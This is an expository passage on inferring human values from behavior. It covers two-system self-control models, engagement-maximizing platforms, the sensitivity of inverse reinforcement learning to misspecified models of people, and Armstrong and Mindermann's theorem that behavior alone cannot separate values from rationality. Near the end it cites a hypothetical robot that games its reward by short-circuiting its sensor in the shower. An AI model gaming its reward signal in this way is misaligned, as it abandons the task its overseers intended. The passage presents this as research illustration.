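Peysakhovich tested both versions on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, either of which ends the walk. He set ψ to 5, high enough that the person would choose a donut for tomorrow as well as for today, but below the limit of 2 × (0.99/0.6)² ≈ 5.4 for a choice two days ahead, so distance still helps the person resist the donut. Starting from a corner, both types detour around the donut to reach the kale. The sophisticated type passes one step away from the donut, while the naive type stays much farther off, because its system 1 always expects the person to go back for the donut and counts every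 step away as a delay. If the donut's reward arrives on reaching it, the penalty for a step away is about 3.2 when the donut is adjacent and 0.7 when it is four steps away.

### Inferring two reward functions

To invert the model, Peysakhovich looks for the reward functions that make the recorded actions most probable. Let θ stand for a candidate pair r₁ and r₂. The analyst calculates the action values Q that a person with those rewards would have, and then the probability of the record:

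P(actions | θ) = Π exp(Q(s,a|θ)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s,b|θ)/β)

The product runs over the recorded choices and the sum over the actions b available each time. This is the usual softmax rule, with β in place of 1/α. Only the calculation of Q differs from ordinary IRL, but this difference makes the search for θ harder. Methods that improved θ in small local steps got stuck on poor answers, so he used a slower global search.

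He simulated walkers who started from every part of the grid and gave each method the true discount factors. Ordinary IRL inferred that both types like donuts, because walkers who start near the donut eat it, and a rational person would do that only for a positive reward. When the two-system method assumed the right type, it inferred that the donut was rewarding for system 1 and unrewarding for system 2. Assuming a sophisticated system 1 when it was naive still gave the right order of preferences, but assuming a naive system 1 when it was sophisticated led to the same kind of error as ordinary IRL.

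An assistant that relied on ordinary IRL would give this person a donut rather than nothing, which lowers their outcome from 0 to −1 under system 2's rewards. The person would then eat the donut, because eating it is worth −1 and refusing it is worth −5. Their choice would seem to confirm the assistant's inference.

The test was generous in supplying the discount factors, because the two systems are distinguishable only if they discount differently. If both used the same factor γ, the naive type's reward function would become

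r₂(s,a) + ψr₁(s,a) + γψ Σ p(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) − ψV₁(s)

This is r₂ + ψr₁ after potential shaping, so the person would behave like a single rational planner with rewards r₂ + ψr₁. The same is true of the sophisticated type. In the example, these combined rewards are 4 for the donut and 1 for kale, and an analyst could not detect the underlying conflict from any amount of behavior. Peysakhovich's analyst could separate the systems because he knew their discount factors, 0.6 and 0.99. With real people, the analyst would have to estimate those factors too.

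### When more use means less benefit

Online platforms make a similar inference when they treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that someone will take them away. Their model leaves out the profit motive and assumes that the platform aims to benefit its users but observes only how long they stay.

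A user views one item after another. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 carries them straight on to the next without a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. If system 1 doesn't take over, system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average until the user has had enough, and nothing afterward. The *span*, q, is the probability that one more item still leaves them interested. The time an item takes would be worth W elsewhere. The averages for a session are then

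length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants to see, and the second covers those they see only because they haven't managed to stop. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give the following results.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
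| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |

A user whose sessions last six items could be getting three times the original benefit or none at all. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p passes 0.8, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes session length always reduces the user's benefit to zero.

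Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful, because content that does so may also be better. If v rises with p, as in v = 3 + p, the benefit peaks at 4.17, when p is about 0.29. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.85, where the benefit is again zero.

Users can also spend longer on a platform and benefit less without any weakness of will. Suppose p is 0, and the platform replaces the original content with items that have a span of 0.75 but are worth only 1.5 each. Sessions double to four items, and the benefit falls from 4 to 2. This might happen when a platform offers a series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximizes use differs from the content that maximizes benefit, the content that maximizes use is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value. If no content is very moreish and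 all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing use comes close to maximizing benefit.

Other evidence can help tell these cases apart. The platform could ask people after each session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform could also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visits, or insert breaks into the feed and see who leaves.

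A break gives system 2 a chance to decide. Suppose one item in five is a break that has no value, doesn't trigger system 1 and doesn't reduce the user's interest. For the very moreish content in the table, sessions fall from 6 items to about 4.3 and the benefit rises from 0 to 1.7. For the original content, sessions rise from 2 items to 2.5, counting the breaks, and the benefit falls from 4 to 3.5. A platform that treated longer sessions as better would make the wrong choice about breaks in both cases. Any conclusion it drew from testing breaks would still depend on its assumption about how they affect people.

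The model also assumes, optimistically, that system 2 correctly predicts how long system 1 will keep the user in a session, and so never starts one that will do more harm than good. At p = 0.9, the average session would last 11 items and have a benefit of −5. A sophisticated user would stay away, but one who didn't foresee the lost time would keep coming back.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't fit the model to platform data, but they cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results count against treating time spent as a direct measure of benefit, but they don't show that impulse is why people spend that time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, which would make p high where data are most plentiful.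 *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) notes that people who complain about angry online debate still engage with posts that provoke outrage. It suggests that they may be giving in to impulse, underestimating the cumulative harm, or choosing from a feed that offers nothing better. Only the first is a failure of self-control, and a break in the feed would do little about the other two.

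### Which system's rewards count

All these judgments of harm and benefit use system 2's preferences as the standard. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat those preferences as the person's actual ones. Peysakhovich considers it an advantage of two-system models that they clearly show whether an intervention helps, whereas with a discounting model the analyst must first decide which period's self to care about. But he adds the condition that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. A discounting model gives an equally clear answer if the analyst makes a similar assumption about one period's self.

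Behavior doesn't always support that assumption. Peysakhovich's sophisticated type maximizes V₂ + ψV₁. Dividing by ψ gives V₁ + V₂/ψ, which leads to the same policy. So someone who values kale and incurs a penalty of 5 per unit for overriding a craving acts exactly like someone who values donuts and incurs a penalty of 0.2 per unit for overriding a concern about health. (If choices are noisy, this also requires changing β in proportion.) An assistant that hid the donuts would help the first person and frustrate the second.

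In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the choice of restaurant can distinguish people who order the same dish for different reasons. Suppose a second woman has the first woman's values, but with u and v swapped, so that she really wants the hamburger but feels pressure to eat well. She also orders the vegetarian dish at lunch, because u + v is unchanged for each dish. But in the morning she would pick a restaurant that serves only hamburgers, which is worth 2 to her, over one that serves both dishes, which is worth 4 − 4 = 0.

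This evidence shows which side a person takes in advance. That is a good but not conclusive reason to favor that side, because people can also be wrong in the morning about what is best for them. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) models someone who expects to be tempted and is also unsure what is best. Such a person has a reason to keep the hamburger on the menu in case it turns out to be better, and an analyst could mistake that caution for a lack of temptation.

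Siding with system 2 can also be a stronger assumption than taking the long-run view in a discounting model. When Evans and colleagues set the discounting aside, the donut's immediate pleasure still counts in full, and so does its later harm. Thaler and Shefrin's planner adds up the doer's pleasures, and Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self shares the tastes of the short-run selves. In these models, impulsive choices are mistaken only in how they weigh the present against the future. Peysakhovich's system 2, however, has its own reward for the donut, −1, which need not include any of system 1's enjoyment.

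If that enjoyment should count as well, the analyst needs to know its size, which behavior doesn't reveal. The cost ψ and the reward r₁ affect choices only through their product, which is 5 for the donut on the grid, so two people can find the donut equally hard to resist but enjoy it by different amounts. If one person has ψ = 5 and an enjoyment of r₁ = 1, the two systems' rewards add up to 0 for the donut and 1 for kale, so kale is better. If the other has ψ = 1.25 and an enjoyment of r₁ = 4, they add up to 3 for the donut and 1 for kale, so the donut is better.

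The cost of control can also be interpreted in two ways. For the person with ψ = 3, eating kale today is worth −2 once the effort of resisting the donut is included, and eating the donut is worth −1. If the effort is a real loss, this person does the best thing available by giving in, and the only way to help is to remove the donut beforehand. If the term merely describes how impulses interfere with choice, eating the donut is a mistake. The same formula fits both interpretations, so the analyst has to decide whether the lapse was weakness of will or a reasonable way to avoid a struggle.

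The assumption that system 2 is right seems safest for cigarettes and donuts, where many people agree with it. It is less safe when the impulse is generous, and the same problem arises when sympathy overrules conscience. Peysakhovich cites research suggesting that people cooperate partly out of system 1 habits, while system 2 works out what benefits them. An assistant that treated system 2's rewards as a person's true values would then help that person resist the urge to share.

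## What a wrong model of the person costs

Nobody has a complete account of human choice, so every behavioral model is to some degree *misspecified*, meaning it differs from how the person really chooses. How much this matters depends on how much the error distorts the inferred values.

### A procrastinator read as noisily rational

Alice, the procrastinator from the earlier example, waits for eight days and writes her paper on the ninth. Writing it has a utility of −1 for her, and the finished paper is worth 4, less 0.1 for each day she waits. The analyst wrongly assumes she is a softmax planner with α = 5 who doesn't discount. For simplicity, the analyst considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: the paper is worth 4 to Alice, or it is worth 0.5 and isn't worth writing.

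If the paper were worth 4, the kind of planner the analyst assumes would start work with a probability of about two thirds on each of the first six days, so the chance of it waiting all six days would be about 0.001. If the paper were worth 0.5, that chance would be 0.76. After six days of waiting, the analyst is therefore 99.8% sure that Alice doesn't care about the paper. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might withdraw the paper to spare her the work, and she would lose the 2.2 she stands to gain by finishing on the last day.

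When Alice finishes, the analyst should be surprised, because someone who valued the paper at 0.5 would finish with a probability of only 0.0015. But the eight days of waiting are stronger evidence, so the analyst remains 89% sure that she doesn't care.

Inferring the noise along with the reward doesn't solve the problem. When Steinhardt and Evans tried this, the estimated reward returned to roughly its starting value once Alice finished, so the analyst learned almost nothing from nine days of observation about how much she cared.

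### Good predictions, wrong values

Choosing the model that predicts best doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In the earlier example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. Suppose the analyst scores each model by the log of the probability it gave to the person's actions. A model that gives boring work a 99% chance every day scores 99 log 0.99 + log 0.01, or about −5.6. A model that includes the goal but gives each day's action only a 94% chance scores 100 log 0.94, or about −6.2, so the analyst rejects it.

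One could object that the details of the work would reveal the goal. For instance, the way a student takes notes makes more sense if an exam is coming. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet language models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to values, such as what the person does on day 100.

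Long-term plans are also hard to learn about because the available data rarely cover them. Internet companies have many short records of different people and few that follow one person for years. If one person is studying and another is relaxing, they may want different things or be at different stages of the same plan. Even the long records are systematically incomplete. They may show a student reading course notes most days, but not the exam or internship that resulted, so an analyst may conclude that the student reads the notes for enjoyment.

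The analyst can also misjudge which of a person's behaviors were choices. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels the blow as an action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an analyst whose model leaves out forgetting would conclude that they want to reset them.

### When a bias makes values easier to infer

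To measure how much ignoring biases harms inference, one needs to know the person's true values, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They altered the standard equation for planning one part at a time.

| Part altered | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random errors (softmax choice) |
| Chances of each outcome | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
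| Rewards | Loss aversion, with large gains and losses felt less than proportionally |
| Adding up rewards | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Too low a discount factor; a short planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored the analyst by *log loss*, which is minus the log of the probability the analyst ends up giving the true reward function. In Alice's case, an analyst who had never watched her would have a log loss of log 2, or 0.69. The analyst who watched her wait for six days has a log loss of 6.5.

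In the simulations, too, treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the analyst worse off than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. The harm was also much larger than the differences between correctly modeled biases. But the model didn't have to be exact to help. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked better than assuming noisy rationality, and so did mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse.

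When the analyst knew the bias exactly, a biased person could reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one. Given enough data, this was true of every bias except loss aversion, at some strength of the bias. Behavior reveals values only if people with different values behave differently, and perfectly rational people with different values often behave the same way. If one option is worth θ and the other 0, a perfect maximizer always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 5. A softmax chooser with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 99% of the time when θ is 5.

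A shortsighted driver can also reveal more about its values than a farsighted one. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two slower cars whatever the weight was, so the analyst learned practically nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if the weight was low, but drove off the road to overtake if it was high enough. Watching this driver reduced the log loss from about 1.39 to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four possibilities to two.

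This is encouraging only for an analyst who already knows the bias and its strength, since the harm comes from not knowing them. Part of the advantage over perfect rationality also comes from softmax noise, which isn't a systematic bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act shortsightedly when demonstrating tasks to robots. That might work for demonstrations, but it doesn't help with records of everyday behavior.

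### How far a small error carries

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which a better model of the person always leads to a better estimate of their values. They measured the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behavior. This is the log of the ratio of an action's real probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the person's actions, and it is zero when the model is exactly right. They measured the error in the values by the squared distance between the true reward parameters θ* and the inferred ones θ̃.

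In the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of a person can make the inferred values badly wrong. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer numbers near 0 or near 1. Their θ is close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval next to 1. Because the interval is so small, a softmax model describes their behavior almost perfectly. But if the only recorded choice falls in that interval, the analyst infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any data set from an environment with continuous actions, a person like this could exist. They consider such people unlikely, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

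They also give a condition that rules such cases out, *strong log-concavity*. For every action, a graph of its log probability against θ must curve downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Such a graph has at most one peak, so an action that becomes less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again later. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

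where D is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. Hong and colleagues call this a linear bound, but it is linear in the squared error. To halve the bound on the error itself, one has to reduce D to a quarter.

The condition can fail in very simple settings. In one three-by-three grid, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a badly wrong answer without knowing it.

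The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, then D is at most

2mR|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where m is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.9, this comes to 1,200. Even with c = 1, that would allow a squared error of 2,400 in a reward that is itself no larger than 3.

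The experiments gave more reassuring results. In three small grids, simulated travelers could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or make a riskier trip to a larger reward, whose size the analyst had to infer. Some travelers were shortsighted, and others overestimated their control over where they went. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the analyst's model of the traveler.

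Ten people then played *Lunar Lander*, and the analyst had to infer the location of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then moved the analyst's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot toward the imitation. The estimate of the pad's location improved as they did so. The test was designed so that each revision brought the model closer to the truth, but a researcher who doesn't know how people choose can't be sure that a revision does that. The analyst also had only one number to infer in each of these tests, which matters a great deal.

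### Wrong discount rates and wrong odds

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reward function as a candidate, and their results are much less reassuring. They ask which errors an analyst with unlimited data can make in modeling behavior and still be certain to identify the best policy, or to rank all policies correctly, in the environment where the person acted.

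| Behavioral model | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice, planning as if without later errors | Any, if the best action is always the likeliest | Wrong α |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfect maximization | None | None |

A softmax model can be wrong about how often and in what way people make mistakes, provided that in every state they choose the best action more often than any other. This condition excludes a smoker who smokes 19 times out of 20 and wishes he didn't, along with most of the systematic biases in this literature.

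None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct rewards. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and around 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees low regret. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the analyst can't be sure that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one.

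This can happen with the person who cooks on 92% of evenings. Cooking is worth −2 to them and the leftovers 5, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the total is 2.5. Suppose the analyst assumes a factor of 0.91. Any values c for cooking and l for leftovers then fit the behavior perfectly, as long as c + 0.91l = 2.5. These include −2.05 and 5, which is nearly right, but also −907.5 and 1,000. An assistant that used the second pair with the person's real discount factor would value cooking at −907.5 + 900 = −7.5 and tell them to order in.

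The rival works only because it contains two enormous rewards that almost cancel. In general, the inferred total at the real discount factor is 2.5 − 0.01l, so an analyst who knows that leftovers are worth between −10 and 10 can be off by at most 0.1. Hong and colleagues found such mild effects largely because their analyst knew every reward in the grid except one, so large rewards could not offset each other. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions may avoid their result, but the analyst must then be sure that the true one is among those that remain.

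The theorem about transition rules depends on a similar cancellation. Suppose a commuter's behavior shows that they value taking the bus 2 more than walking. The bus is on time 60% of the time, but the analyst thinks it is 50%. The analyst could conclude that an on-time bus is worth 4 and a late one 0, which at the real odds makes the bus worth 2.4. But values of −96 for an on-time bus and 100 for a late one fit the behavior equally well, and at the real odds they make the bus worth −17.6. Wrongly assuming that the commuter knows the real odds, as with the lottery tickets, leads to the same kind of error.

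Skalse and Abate also show that no behavioral model in which policies vary continuously with rewards can guarantee a good result after a small error in the observed policy. One reason is that people who are almost indifferent behave alike. A diner with α = 1 who values soup 0.01 more than curry orders it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference orders it 49.75% of the time. It would take tens of thousands of meals to tell them apart. The mistake hardly matters here, since serving the wrong dish lowers the diner's reward by only 0.01. It is still the largest possible error under Skalse and Abate's distance, which ignores the scale of the rewards.

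Skalse and Abate criticize the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use to compare reward functions. Doubling every reward changes no ranking but can produce a large squared distance, while two reward functions with tiny values can be opposites and still be close together. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they acknowledge both limitations. Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, in which one bad rival reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee, so they don't establish how often an analyst with sensible priors would go badly wrong.

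### Bounding the error without describing it

An analyst can avoid a wrong account of how people err by assuming only how much they lose by it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to set a limit on each person's regret. Their method returns the *feasible reward set*, every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. All the people must share one reward function, and the analyst must know the discount factor and the transition rule. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that regret is on the same scale for every reward function.

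Suppose the smoker's reward is s for smoking and 1 − s for abstaining, and the true value of s is 0.2. Since he smokes 95% of the time, his regret is 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.57.

| Declared limit on regret | Values of s that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.2 | 0.39 to 1 |
| 0.57 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 to 1 |

A limit of 0 or 0.2 gives a more precise answer, but that answer excludes the truth. A limit of 0.57 is safe but leaves open whether he would rather smoke or abstain. To narrow the range safely, the analyst needs data on other people. If someone with the same values never smokes, and the analyst can put an upper bound of 0.1 on that person's regret, then s can't be above 0.55.

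Adding people never enlarges the set of reward functions under which everyone's regret stays within their declared limit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this set can shrink to only the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves nearly optimally. This requires people's mistakes to be varied enough, and the declared limits close enough to their real regret, that under every wrong reward function someone's regret exceeds their limit.

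They tested this on a large grid with 20 portals, some of which were shortcuts. Each simulated traveler knew about only one portal. The score for each inferred reward function was the regret it assigned to the truly best routes. As the number of travelers rose from 1 to 20, this regret fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while for maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. In a second test, they used the method to train a small language model on answers from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL.

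Each of these demonstrators lacked knowledge that others had. But adding more people won't help if they all give in to the same temptation.

An analyst who has to act usually needs to choose one reward function from the set, and that choice brings back an assumption about rationality. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline, such as acting at random. For the smoker alone, this gives s = 1, the conclusion that he cares only about smoking. The rule presupposes that the demonstrators do much better than the baseline, but the smoker does worse by his own values than someone who decides by tossing a coin.

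When the limits on regret are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. This is practical for a task with a measurable result, but an analyst inferring human values would have to measure performance against the values they are trying to find out.

### How rational language models take people to be

A language model has no explicit model of human behavior, but researchers can test what it predicts people will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared such predictions with a large data set of human decisions. It tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Both when predicting people's choices and when simulating them, the models came closer to expected value theory than people do.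 That theory assumes people always choose the option with the highest average payoff. For instance, it predicts that someone will take a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $45, but many people would take the $45.

Liu and colleagues also compared what models and people infer from other people's decisions, and found that the two were highly correlated. They think this is because people, too, tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behavior. This is a reason to doubt human judgment as a standard for inferred values, which is how Evans and colleagues used it for the walks to the restaurant.

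More recent tests mostly examine language models' own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes the models as consistent and driven by outcomes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains when given no other instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers on preference tasks, but often gave rational answers on belief tasks.

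None of these three findings shows whether current models still overestimate people's rationality, because a model could choose rationally itself and correctly predict that people won't. *Sparks of Rationality* gives an example of a model that distinguishes the rational choice from the one a frightened person might make. When told to show fear, it reasons that the expected values favor gambling but avoids the gamble. However, the instructions named the emotion to imitate, while an analyst inferring values has to recognize a bias without being told what it is.

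## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from rationality

To recognize an unfamiliar bias, an analyst must infer both how a person chooses and what the person values. The methods so far consider only a few behavioral models, such as naive discounting or a second system with its own rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) allow every possible way of choosing. They prove that no amount of observed behavior can then rule out any values. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many explanations fit, doesn't solve the problem.

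### One habit, four explanations

A *planner* is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). It does the same job as a behavioral model, but the analyst doesn't know it in advance. The planner includes all of a person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. If p(R) equals the observed policy π, the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π and is a *decomposition* of π.

Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards range from −1 to 1 and consider policies that pick one definite action in each state. They assume that the analyst knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behavior would not resolve any remaining ambiguity.

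Suppose a man always takes the donut when his cafeteria offers a donut or a salad.

| Explanation | Reward for donut | Reward for salad | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational donut lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational donut hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Automaton | 0 | 0 | Takes the donut whatever the rewards are |
| Weak-willed salad lover | 0 | 1 | Adds 1.5 to anything sweet, then takes the higher total |

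All four explanations predict that he eats a donut every day, but the right way to help him depends on which one is true. An assistant that orders his lunch should get a donut for the donut lover, a salad for the donut hater or the salad lover, and either one for the automaton.

The analyst cannot settle the question by asking him, because speech is behavior too, and the complete policy already includes everything he would say. If he says he wishes he ate more salad, he may be the salad lover confessing a weakness, the donut lover who enjoys sounding disciplined, or the automaton with a rule that produces the sentence.

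### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, if a planner can produce π at all, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. Complete knowledge of the man's behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never behave as he does, such as one that always takes the healthiest food.

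Suppose the reward for each food can only be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine reward functions. A planner maps each reward function to a choice of donut or salad, so there are 2⁹ = 512 planners. For any given reward function, 256 planners map it to the donut. If the analyst initially considers all pairs of planner and reward function equally likely, seeing the man choose the donut rules out half the planners for each reward function but leaves all nine reward functions equally likely.

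Analysts don't usually start there. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over the planners p

The analyst cannot evaluate the formula without P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose the analyst considers only the rational planner and the anti-rational one, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and thinks the man is as likely to love donuts as to hate them. After seeing him eat one donut, the analyst is 90% sure that he loves them, and is still 90% sure after a thousand, because a rational donut lover and an anti-rational donut hater would both be certain to eat every one.

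### Why another environment does not help

A second environment helped the analyst infer the values of the person who cooked on 92% of evenings, but only because the analyst knew how that person planned. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh use the term *experimental* for ambiguity that new environments can resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that not knowing someone's rationality creates another kind of ambiguity, which new environments might not remove.

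Suppose the cafeteria moves the donuts to a counter down the hall, and the man now takes the salad. All four explanations can still fit his behavior, although most people would conclude that he had been giving in to temptation. The weak-willed explanation fits if the 1.5 points for sweetness disappear when he can't see the donuts. The rational donut lover may dislike the walk enough to make a distant donut worth −0.2. Reversing the signs of the rational man's values again gives an anti-rational man who behaves identically, and the automaton may follow a rule of taking whatever is nearest.

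To favor the weak-willed explanation, the analyst has to assume that nearby temptations distort choice and that a short walk wouldn't deter someone who really loved donuts. These assumptions are sensible, but observing him in the two cafeterias doesn't establish them. Observing him in more environments would reveal more of his policy, but an unrestricted planner could still be made to fit whatever he did.

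Changing the rewards would be more informative, because the analyst could then observe how the same planner behaves under different known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which accepts the theorem, suggests collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards are known, much as Reddy and colleagues did to infer beliefs. This requires a new assumption, that people plan the same way for an experimenter's goals as for their own.

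### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that acts without knowing the planner can't guarantee a good result. The proof comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its sensor. If the robot trusts the sensor, it will stay in the shower. It could bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the shower reading could be correct and the cake reading faulty. Without some assumption about which faults are possible, it has no basis for a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating behavior as a signal of values that the planner distorts.

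The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let V be the total reward that the assistant's policy earns under R, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn. The assistant's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Now choose the R with the widest gap between M and m. That gap is the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function, so

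largest regret of the assistant's policy ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy

For example, suppose an assistant orders ten lunches for the man, each a donut or a salad. Either each donut is worth 1 to him and each salad −1, or the reverse. If the assistant orders d donuts, its regret is 20 − 2d in the first case and 2d in the second. Ordering five of each limits the regret to 10, half of the maximum, and no other order guarantees less. An assistant that settles on one explanation and orders ten donuts risks a regret of 20. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar case with two states, only one of which is valuable. An agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

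This is a worst-case bound, so it gives equal weight to the possibilities that the man loves donuts and that he hates them. An analyst who is 90% sure that he loves them would order ten donuts and expect a regret of only 2. But the 90% comes from the analyst's prior, and observing more of the man's behavior cannot correct that prior if it is wrong.

### Adding a preference for simplicity

Results like these are known as *no-free-lunch theorems*, after a family of proofs that no method works well on every conceivable problem. They rarely worry scientists, because scientists don't treat every conceivable explanation as equally likely. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, we draw the line. This preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit is called Occam's razor.

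Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a million sevens has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all of them. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

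Three peculiar decompositions are always close to the shortest possible, so a prior of this sort may not favor the explanation a sensible person would give. These decompositions are *degenerate* in the sense that each just restates the policy in another form.

| Degenerate pair | Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows π whatever the rewards are | Wants nothing |
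| Greedy | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Wants to do anything else |

The degenerate pairs are short because a few instructions can turn any compatible pair into each of them. Running the compatible pair's planner on its reward function gives π. The indifferent pair then needs a planner that ignores the rewards and follows π, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy pair needs a reward of 1 for following π and a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. If each conversion takes at most c bits, we can start from the shortest compatible pair, so each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's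 Proposition 7.

An assistant that accepted the greedy pair would help the smoker get every cigarette he would have smoked anyway. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop him from doing everything he does, including eating and sleeping. If it accepted the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

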